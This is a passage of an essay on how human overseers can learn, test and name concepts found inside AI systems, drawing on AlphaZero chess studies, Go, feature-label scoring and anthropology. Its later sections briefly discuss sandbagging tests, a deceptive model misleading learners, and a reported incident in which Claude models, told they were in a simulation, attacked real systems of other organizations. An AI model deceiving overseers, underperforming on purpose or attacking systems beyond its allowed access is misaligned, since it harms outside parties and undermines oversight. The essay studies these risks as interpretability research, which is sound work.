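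Earlier work on chess networks searched them for human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between known chess concepts and the program's activations, although the program was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. The drop could also mean that the network discards information it no longer needs for choosing a move, and a search for human concepts can't show which explanation is right.

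### Comparing the chosen line with the rejected ones

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) uses this contrast to find concepts without labels. The reasoning is that if a plan has a purpose, something in the network's activations should be consistently higher along the selected line than along a rejected one.

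Let z⁺ be the activation after move t of the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same point of a rejected line. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the sizes of its entries) such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every move t.

Making the sum small pushes most entries to zero, so that v keeps only what it needs to separate the lines. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a worked example has to demand some lead, say 1. Here is an invented layer with three neurons:

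| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 2) |
| After move 2 | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |

The smallest vector that gives the preferred line a lead of 1 after each move is (0, 0, 0.5). The first neuron separates the lines only after move 2 and the second only after move 1, but the third separates them after both.

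For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equal, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident. They searched two layers in which AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, which has 16,384 neurons, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and grandmasters' games spanned 7,857.

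The method assumes that a concept is a single direction and that one concept explains a plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method will miss concepts stored in other ways, and that a real plan may combine several concepts.

### Which concepts were new and teachable

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they either represent ideas every strong player knows or apply only to the position they came from. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions' Elo ratings were 75 points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

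They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For every vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher along that vector than a rejected line at each step. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest. For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

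Students who trained on a concept's puzzles learned to solve new ones much faster than the comparison students. After fifty passes through a small set of puzzles, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

A further filter compared each remaining vector with human play. The researchers ran grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in the resulting activations. They did the same with AlphaZero's own games, then calculated

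novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AZ‖²,

where v_human is the closest copy of v that a given number of directions from human games can build, and v_AZ is the closest copy from the same number of AlphaZero's directions. A concept passed only if the score favoured AlphaZero however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so of 1,000 candidates about 17 would survive both filters.

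The score measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. AlphaZero plays for the best move, whereas a human player also considers the opponent's weaknesses, energy and remaining time. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it in games because it is too risky, and the filter would then count it as new.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to solve the puzzles unaided. In the second, they reviewed the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

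| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player the paper prints a gain of 6 points, which is what 7 out of 16 would give.)

The players' remarks were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural", and one thought a solution very nice but hard to spot even after seeing it. One puzzle shows what they meant. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, which invites a black pawn to attack it from h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems only to move the pawn. But a few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points of material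 for six by the usual count. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

In the other puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, but went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

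Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions share. They summarize the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. A strong player could describe many plans this way, so these descriptions would not be enough to pick out the next example. By the definitions used here, the concept is at best teachable and not yet describable.

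### Did the players learn the concept?

If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by chance about one time in sixteen. The results for individual concepts were more mixed, with players improving on eight of the 13, staying level on three and getting worse on two. All 13 had passed the test with the student network, so success with a network doesn't guarantee success with a person.

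The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the results for individual concepts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If the standard error measures the spread across concepts in the usual way, these results imply that it is at least 0.3, which puts the gain fewer than three standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement, but no stronger than one would expect from four people and about a hundred puzzles.

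The players improved, but it is less clear what they learned. They might have picked up a general lesson, such as "don't trust the obvious move here", and scored better on every concept without learning any of them. The researchers had picked positions where two very strong programs chose different moves, so the obvious move was probably often wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for unexpected ideas anyway, which is plausible but untested. Their experiments with networks give some reason for doubt, because student networks trained on one concept's puzzles also got better at random positions.

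A control condition could have separated the explanations. The researchers used lessons on random positions as a control for the networks, but they had no control for the players. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each player on concepts that another player had studied. If a player improved only on the concepts they had studied themselves, general caution could not explain the improvement. Such a test would have taken more time from some of the world's best players, who had each already worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles.

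Even a specific improvement might come from learning a related idea rather than the concept. A player who had learned "provoke a pawn move before retreating" would solve the bishop puzzle and perhaps others like it, but AlphaZero's concept also covers the quiet queen move. Four puzzles per concept are unlikely to reveal the difference. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts as successfully taught, but it is safer to say that the players learned something that helped them find AlphaZero's moves, and that for some concepts this may have been the concept itself.

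The grandmasters did not learn any new words. Schut and colleagues say a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it resemble an existing idea, but they did not coin one. Without a term, a grandmaster who wanted to teach others what they had learned would have to use chess positions, as the researchers did.

### What Go players learned after 2017

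Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. People have learned from Go programs far stronger than any human, and these programs are now standard in serious study. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has rated above 3,900 Elo, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

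*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, summarizes the findings of Choi and co-workers. They found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

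Players might have improved for some other reason, so Shin and co-workers looked at Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program. These players did not improve significantly, whereas their peers with access did. The army players are a useful comparison group, which the chess study lacked, though military service may also have left them less time to practice.

Players could also have raised their scores by memorizing the moves the program played most often. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and then keep them in use. But copying alone would produce little that is new, and Shin and co-workers also found in 2023 that greater novelty in human moves was associated with better moves after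 the programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* adds that their data showed a remarkable increase in new opening play between 2018 and 2021.

A move that no human had played before still doesn't prove understanding, because the player may have memorized it from the program, and openings are the easiest part of a game to memorize. No one extracted a concept from a Go program and checked whether players had acquired it, so the Go studies show convincingly that people learned something but not what they learned. Because these studies measured moves, they also leave open whether players developed a vocabulary for what they had learned. The chess study did identify the concepts, but it can't show convincingly that people learned them.

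### A model that acts as the tutor

AlphaZero's teaching was limited because it gave every player the same kind of material and could not detect what a player had misunderstood. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, so that they could find out why their plans fail.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Been Kim and four co-workers at Google DeepMind, proposes that a language model teach people about itself over a long conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and has misunderstood, and offer help without being asked. Meanwhile, the learner would build up a picture of how the model works. Kim and co-workers contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its active participation.

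One example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a concept under a provisional name, such as "super_chess_37", and design puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask questions during the lessons. Afterward, the model would write a report that other people could check, because a private conversation leaves a group of overseers with nothing to discuss.

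One could test whether the lesson worked by asking the learner to predict how the model would classify new cases. Comparing teaching methods is harder, because the learner's replies determine what the model does next, so no two people receive the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models in place of human learners during development, and real people for the final test.

Kim and co-workers also acknowledge a more basic weakness in the proposal. A model may be unable to explain its own behavior accurately, just as most native speakers can't explain the grammar they use, so it could give a fluent lesson on a concept it doesn't have. The method also relies on the model cooperating, and a deceptive model could use its account of the user's beliefs to mislead them. For that reason, they recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high. They also suggest combining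 the two approaches by changing a model's activations while it explains itself and checking whether the explanation matches the effect.

Their paper contains no experiments. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) has a similar name but a different goal, which is to design statistical models that are easy for AI agents to read. It is still relevant to the idea of using models as stand-in learners. Its readability tests predicted how well agents performed later, but its developers say it is unclear how well such tests measure what people can understand, and they leave that question to future user studies.

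### Restating a machine's discovery in familiar terms

Sometimes one example is enough, if people can study it until they find a familiar way to describe it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its rates of change. If the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, two different points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that, for such maps, no two different points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

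It is false in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give a computer-checked proof for a map that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

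u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone can check that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that the determinant is always −2. But it's hard to see from the formula why it works. The determinant is constant only if as many as 1,329 coefficients cancel, which seems very unlikely.

The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation on his blog What's new, titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already found a geometric explanation, but Tao wanted one that used less advanced algebra and left fewer unexplained coincidences. He starts with ordinary multiplication. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is the product of a linear factor and a quadratic one in three different ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. The product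 alone doesn't show which pair was multiplied, but someone who knows that the linear factor was close to x − 1 can recover the pair, even if the product changes slightly. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be.

The rest of the argument turns this into a map on three-dimensional space. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring the resultant of the two factors to equal 1. The resultant is zero only when the factors share a root, so this also rules out the cases in which nearby pairs could be confused. He then keeps only the pairs whose product has a particular coefficient equal to 1. The remaining pairs correspond exactly to the points of three-dimensional space, by a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao can verify this step by calculation, but says he has no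 completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Most of the strangeness is gone, though, and a reader who knows school algebra can follow the central idea. How much strangeness remains depends on the explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

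Tao explained the map, but not the concepts Fable used to find it. The model may have found it by a route unrelated to factoring cubics. An overseer who wanted to know what the model was doing would still need to examine its activations or its working. The map was also unusually easy to study, because it has an exact formula, mathematicians can check every step, and they already had words such as "root" and "factor" for the parts.

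### Where teaching by example breaks down

The chess study could recruit champions, and Schut and colleagues say that other players may need different teaching methods. Many model concepts have no comparable group of experts. Language models form most of their features while learning to predict the next token of a text, a task nobody practises as a career. Expertise can also hinder learning. Schut and colleagues think grandmasters have fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies its concepts more flexibly.

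Learners also need to find out quickly whether they were right. A Go player can use a program to check every move, thousands of times a year. A computer can also show at once whether a feature in a language model was active on a given text. That feedback teaches an overseer to recognize the category, but not to predict its consequences. If a feature becomes active when a model begins a plan that will cause harm six months later, the overseer might see only a few outcomes in a career.

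The number of properties that a concept depends on matters even more. Suppose cases differ in 20 yes-or-no properties. If a concept depends on one of them, five well-chosen examples can be enough to identify it, because each can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. If it depends on all 20 in no regular pattern, a learner would have to see all 1,048,576 combinations. Chess concepts are presumably much closer to the first case, and grandmasters already know what tends to matter, so they can ignore most of what is on the board. The tiny image patterns that classifiers use may be near the second. They are spread over thousands of pixels, and people who look straight at them do only slightly better than chance.

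## Testing whether the overseer has understood

The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after their lessons, but a player could have improved either by learning a concept or just by growing suspicious of obvious moves, and the score doesn't show which. Anthropologists have a similar difficulty when they feel sure they understand a foreign category and need a way to find out if they are wrong.

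### An ethnographic standard and four tests

In 1957 Ward Goodenough proposed that a culture is what a newcomer would need to know to behave in ways its members accept. He later described culture as knowledge, the end product of learning, in a passage quoted in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986). Charles Frake applied Goodenough's 1957 standard to the Subanun of the Philippines in a 1964 essay on how to ask for a drink. A visitor who says "I want a drink" in flawless Subanun may be praised for fluency but not get a drink, because drinkers also have to know what kind of talk belongs at each stage of the occasion.

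The standard is based on performance, so it suits concepts that nobody can define. But it relies on members of a community who react to mistakes. When a Zande man blamed witchcraft for his own lie, everyone present laughed, and Evans-Pritchard could learn from that. No community corrects an overseer who misapplies a model's concept, so the overseer has to compare their judgements with measurements of the model. An overseer who has grasped an unnamed concept should be able to sort unseen cases as the model does, predict the effects of changing the concept's activation, use the concept in new combinations, and agree with other people who learned it separately.

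Sorting and prediction can both expose a mistake, as with a feature that Ronge and colleagues examined in Meta's Llama 3.1. Its automatic label was "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". An overseer who trusted the label would sort café reviews correctly but misclassify passages that mention coffins. They would also expect suppressing the feature to have no effect on how the model continues a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. But the model normally continued with "coffin", and with the feature suppressed it continued with words such as "casket".

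Tests that combine the new concept with another condition can expose learners who have only picked up a habit that worked in the lessons. Suppose someone learns good_M, the trained word for a model's own idea of a good answer, from pairs in which the better answer is always the longer one. They might pass any number of similar tests by choosing the longer answer. That habit won't help them pick the best good_M answer from several of equal length, so only a learner who has noticed something else about the concept will do better than chance.

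### Scoring a label by its predictions

Researchers already automate the sorting test for feature labels, with a language model in place of the human learner. The method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages together with one neuron's activations in GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation at every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â:

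r = Σ(a − mean of a)(â − mean of â) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(â − mean of â)²]

Perfect predictions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 0 on the four words "bring coffee and tea". The explanation "hot drinks" leads to predictions of 0, 8, 0 and 8, which score 0.58 because the explanation fits "coffee" but is too broad and also covers "tea".

OpenAI's summary of the work reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It suggests that some neurons might represent several concepts at once, or a single concept that people don't understand or have words for, but a low score can't show which is true of a given neuron.

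High scores were not very reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as a claim about when its neuron is active. Even among the 0.6 per cent of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained, only 64 per cent of the predicted activations occurred.

Predicting a number for every token also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that take less, in which the scoring model answers only yes or no. In detection, the model is given a label and predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some words marked and predicts whether they are the ones the label describes. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, fuzzing scores matched the ratings most closely,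 with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection.

More recent results suggest caution about all three. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features of the small model Pythia-160M on four collections of text. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and average detection scores from 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. But when the researchers drew a new random sample of example passages, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would. Rewording the labels alone substantially changed the fuzzing scores of individual features. An overseer who chooses a feature to monitor because its label scored highest may therefore have chosen one whose label scored well by chance.

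A scorer may also be able to pass without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing tests in which the active passages are 17 tokens long and usually have the feature's strongest activation in the middle. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle (ninth) token is marked. On tests for 500 GPT-2 features, the rule averaged 98 per cent accuracy across active and inactive passages, while language models that had read the labels averaged 84 per cent. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and under a different assumption about where some of them fell, the rule scored 88 per cent. In the few cases that could show whether the language models used this shortcut, they rarely did, so their scores may well reflect the labels, though the scores alone don't prove it.

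Chen's remedy is to compare each score with the score for a wrong label. On passages cut from ordinary text at random points, one scoring model had a correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. Tests of human learners need a similar control, which the chess study lacked. If every practice passage has the important word in the middle, people may learn only to look at the middle.

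### Strong cases and borderline cases

A label's score depends heavily on which active passages the test includes. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 inactive passages and 100 active ones, with ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Labels written from only the most strongly activating passages were concise and worked well for ruling out inactive passages, but they missed many of the weaker active ones. Labels written from the whole range missed fewer, though some were too vague to be useful. Both kinds did worst on the weakest activations.

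For example, a label might correctly match all ten passages in the strongest group, nine in the next, and so on down to one in the weakest, and correctly exclude 95 of the 100 inactive passages. Its average accuracy would be 97.5 per cent (the mean of 100 and 95) if the test used only the strongest group, but 75 per cent if it used all ten, because the label matches only 55 of the 100 active passages.

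Some of the weakest activations may be noise or traces of a second concept, so a learner whose judgments don't match them hasn't necessarily misunderstood. Researchers can check whether these activations affect the model's output before counting mismatches as errors.

Labels can miss strong activations too. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled as referring to "exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It was strongly active on text about those subjects, but also on text about a photographer setting the exposure for a sunset. Another language model wrote the label, presumably after being given few passages about cameras.

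The most informative test cases for an unnamed concept are those that a familiar word gets wrong. Suppose a learner has to judge which of 100 objects a Himba speaker would call *serandu*, and "red" gives the right answer for all but five, which are pink. A learner who knows only "red" would score 95 per cent overall but zero on the pink objects. An overseer's test should therefore include many cases where the nearest existing word or phrase gives a different answer from the model. Without them, a high score may mean only that the learner already had a similar concept.

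### Predicting the effect of a change

Because labels of this kind are based on when a feature is active, Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring to test descriptions of its effects. They let a model write some text normally and some while they steer it with a feature. A second model then judges how probable the label z is as a description of each text, and the score is the average gain:

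S = E[log p(z | steered text)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)]

If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the ordinary text and 1 in 50 after the steered text, the gain is the natural log of 20, or about 3.0. Strong enough steering makes almost any feature look interpretable, because the model starts repeating the same few words. Fair comparisons therefore use steering strengths that change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount.

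In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature made the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. Someone who had seen only those passages might have reported a concept with no name, even though a familiar word describes the feature's effect. Overseers should look at both what activates a feature and what it causes before concluding that their language has no word for it.

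Intervention scoring tests a label after the intervention, but an overseer has to predict. One could give the overseer a prompt and three continuations, one steered with the concept and two steered equally hard with other features, and ask which was steered with the concept. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Ronge and colleagues found that steering often had chaotic effects in early layers and little effect in late ones, so the test needs a layer and a strength at which the effect is known to be stable.

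An overseer who passes the test may still know only what happens on average. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the claim that changing an activation makes refusals more frequent from the claim that it would have stopped the model from complying with one particular harmful request. People investigating an incident usually want to establish the second kind of claim, which Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

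### Estimating competence from agreement alone

Sometimes overseers have no activation to check their judgments against. They may have to judge whether a long plan shows a concept at all, or apply the concept to transcripts from a model whose internals they can't inspect. Anthropologists usually have the same problem, because they don't know the right answers or which of their informants know them.

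James Boster led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens, stopped at each manioc plant and asked what kind it was. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again later, which suggests that they knew the plants. Romney and colleagues used this finding to develop the cultural consensus model, which estimates each informant's competence from the pattern of agreement among informants.

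Let D be an informant's competence, the probability that they know the answer to a question. Otherwise they guess, and on a yes-or-no question half of their guesses are right. Their chance of answering correctly is therefore

D + (1 − D)/2 = (1 + D)/2.

Two informants give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. If they answer independently, their match rate m is

m = (1 + D₁)(1 + D₂)/4 + (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/4 = (1 + D₁D₂)/2,

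so 2m − 1 = D₁D₂. Twice the match rate minus one equals the product of the two competences.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have each learned an unnamed concept from separate lessons, and they sort the same several hundred new passages.

| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying Ada's two products and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of her competence, 0.64 × 0.56 / 0.48 ≈ 0.747, so her competence is about 0.86. Dividing her products by 0.86 gives about 0.74 for Ben and 0.65 for Cleo. If the model's assumptions hold, we can estimate without an answer key that Ada, Ben and Cleo sort about 93, 87 and 82 per cent of the passages correctly.

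The competences also help settle disagreements. Suppose Ada says yes to a passage while Ben and Cleo say no, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. Ada is right 13.7 times for every time she is wrong. For Ben and Cleo the figures are 6.7 and 4.7, which multiply to about 31. The odds therefore favour no by about 2.3 to 1, even though Ada is the best of the three. When all three agree, the odds in favour of their answer are more than 400 to 1.

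With three people, the equations have as many unknowns as match rates, so they will nearly always have a solution, whether or not the model is appropriate. Four people give six match rates for four unknowns, so the match rates can fail to fit the model. Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four informants in familiar domains.

### When agreement is not knowledge

The model assumes that each question has one correct answer, the same for every informant. It also assumes that informants answer independently, so they agree only because each has some access to the truth, and that each informant is equally competent on every question. The derivation also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options.

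An overseer's test could easily violate any of these assumptions. If two groups learned different concepts from the lessons, there is no common answer, though this tends to show up as low agreement between the groups. Borderline passages are harder than clear ones, so a single competence score may describe neither well. Romney and colleagues found the method robust to differences in difficulty, but analysing borderline passages separately would be sensible. Guessing habits are a worse problem. Most features are inactive on most text, so people who are unsure may always say no. Two annotators who have learned nothing and always say no will agree on every passage, and the formula will give them perfect competence scores.

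Shared human bias breaks the assumption of independence, and it is the most serious threat to using the model here. Suppose three annotators all think the "exposure" feature concerns only hazards and experiences. They sort 100 passages, and all three get 80 right but wrongly say no to the 20 about photography. Their match rates are 1, so their estimated competence is also 1, even though each is wrong a fifth of the time. Adding more annotators with the same idea would only make the result look more secure.

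This is much less of a problem for ethnographers. If every knowledgeable Aguaruna gardener calls a plant by the same name, that is its name. But annotators of a model's concept are outsiders, so they can all agree and still be wrong about what the model does. Their agreement can show that they learned the same thing from the lessons, which matters if they are going to discuss it. To find out whether that thing is the model's concept, overseers should sort at least some passages for which the activations are available. If Ada's estimated competence implies that she sorts 93 per cent of passages correctly, but only 75 per cent of her answers match the activations, the annotators probably share an error. The passages that several of them got wrong are a good place to look for it.

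### Why people overrate their own understanding

Asking overseers whether they understand would be much quicker, but their answers would be unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Later researchers used Rozenblit and Keil's data to estimate the size of this illusion of explanatory depth at about half a standard deviation.

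People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This is a concern for anyone trying to understand how a network works. Expertise doesn't reliably help. According to research that Gaviria and Corredor review, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not how well they could explain everyday devices. People also overrate their knowledge of a topic when they think that others in their community understand it, so one confident specialist could lead an oversight team to overestimate what it knows.

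Words can produce a similar illusion. In the four experiments of *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings*, children and adults overestimated how well they knew word meanings because they underestimated how much they rely on outside sources to determine exactly what a word refers to. An overseer who uses a coined word like good_M every day could feel they know what it means while relying entirely on the researchers who trained it. AI-written explanations add another risk. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people who trust a source may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and that this illusion is likely to grow as answers become easier to get.

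*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists use preregistration, committing to predictions and methods before seeing the data. Overseers could do the same by recording in advance how they expect the model to sort each case and respond to each intervention, and what score would count as a failure. Preregistration matters most for teachable concepts. The participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study noticed the gaps in their knowledge when they tried to write an explanation, but someone who has learned a concept only from examples has no explanation to attempt, so wrong predictions may be the only sign that they have misunderstood it.

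## Should interpretability accept concepts without words?

An overseer might learn to sort new cases by a concept, and to predict the effect of steering it, without finding words for it. Researchers disagree about whether to accept such a concept as a finding. Some think the field must, because it would otherwise miss part of what drives a model's behaviour. Others want a description first, some expect the problem to shrink as models improve, and some would rather build models that use only concepts people have chosen.

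### Dangers that nobody has thought to test for

People design each safety test around a danger they can already describe. To test for sandbagging, researchers define it as deliberate underperformance and set up a situation in which a model would benefit from doing badly. Pierucci and colleagues consider such tests essential but argue that a model's behaviour may also depend on distinctions that no test covers. An agent's choices might depend on a combination of how closely people are watching, how uncertain the situation is and which tools are available, without fitting deception, obedience or any other familiar category.

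Pierucci and colleagues argue that a readable explanation can leave out much of what caused an action, and they illustrate this with incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems belonging to other organizations. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which seems to explain why it attacked, but making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that an unnamed concept was responsible.

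Training models to cooperate with one another might make unnamed concepts more common. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela on agents that had learned to communicate in human language. When the agents were then rewarded only for succeeding at a shared task, their messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. In other experiments, a communication system reshaped how agents represented what they saw. If both effects occur in large models, training could favour categories that help the models coordinate, even if people can't understand them.

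Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, also allow for concepts without words. They treat human interpretability as "a property of some concepts" and do not require it of all. In the next part of the survey, however, they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. Their theory therefore includes unnamed concepts but provides no unit for measuring them.

All this is a good reason to search for unnamed concepts, but it is not evidence that language models contain dangerous ones, and the search has found no dangerous ones so far. Accepting concepts whose meaning no one can state also leaves critics with fewer ways to show that a claimed concept is not real. The case for such a concept then depends mostly on predictions made in advance.

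### Decisions that need reasons

American law entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. An applicant who is told "your income is too low" can produce a payslip. If the reason were "feature 20,417 was too high", the applicant could not dispute it and the lender's staff could not defend it, because neither would know what it meant. The best argument for insisting on words is that people who make decisions about others owe them an explanation they can dispute, and they need language to dispute it.

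Regulators can do some auditing without words for a model's concepts. If a lender's model uses a feature that nobody can name, a regulator can measure whether it is higher for one ethnic group than another, and whether suppressing it would change who gets a loan. If the feature mostly tracks ethnicity, the regulator can forbid its use. But if it tracks nothing familiar, the regulator cannot judge whether it is a fair basis for refusing someone credit, because that depends on what the feature represents.

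Requiring words for concepts might also protect researchers from errors made by their own tools, since a sparse autoencoder can merge several familiar features into one that looks alien. But this protection is weak because features that fail to recur can also have convincing labels. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 features whose labels seem most relevant to malice and finds nothing wrong. The team could still miss a feature that contributes to deception because its label sounds harmless.

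Even careful explanations in exact language can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts, all stated in such language, to explain how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, a generalization of clock arithmetic. Chughtai and co-workers proposed an algorithm in 2023. Stander and co-workers argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and co-workers showed that both accounts were incomplete.

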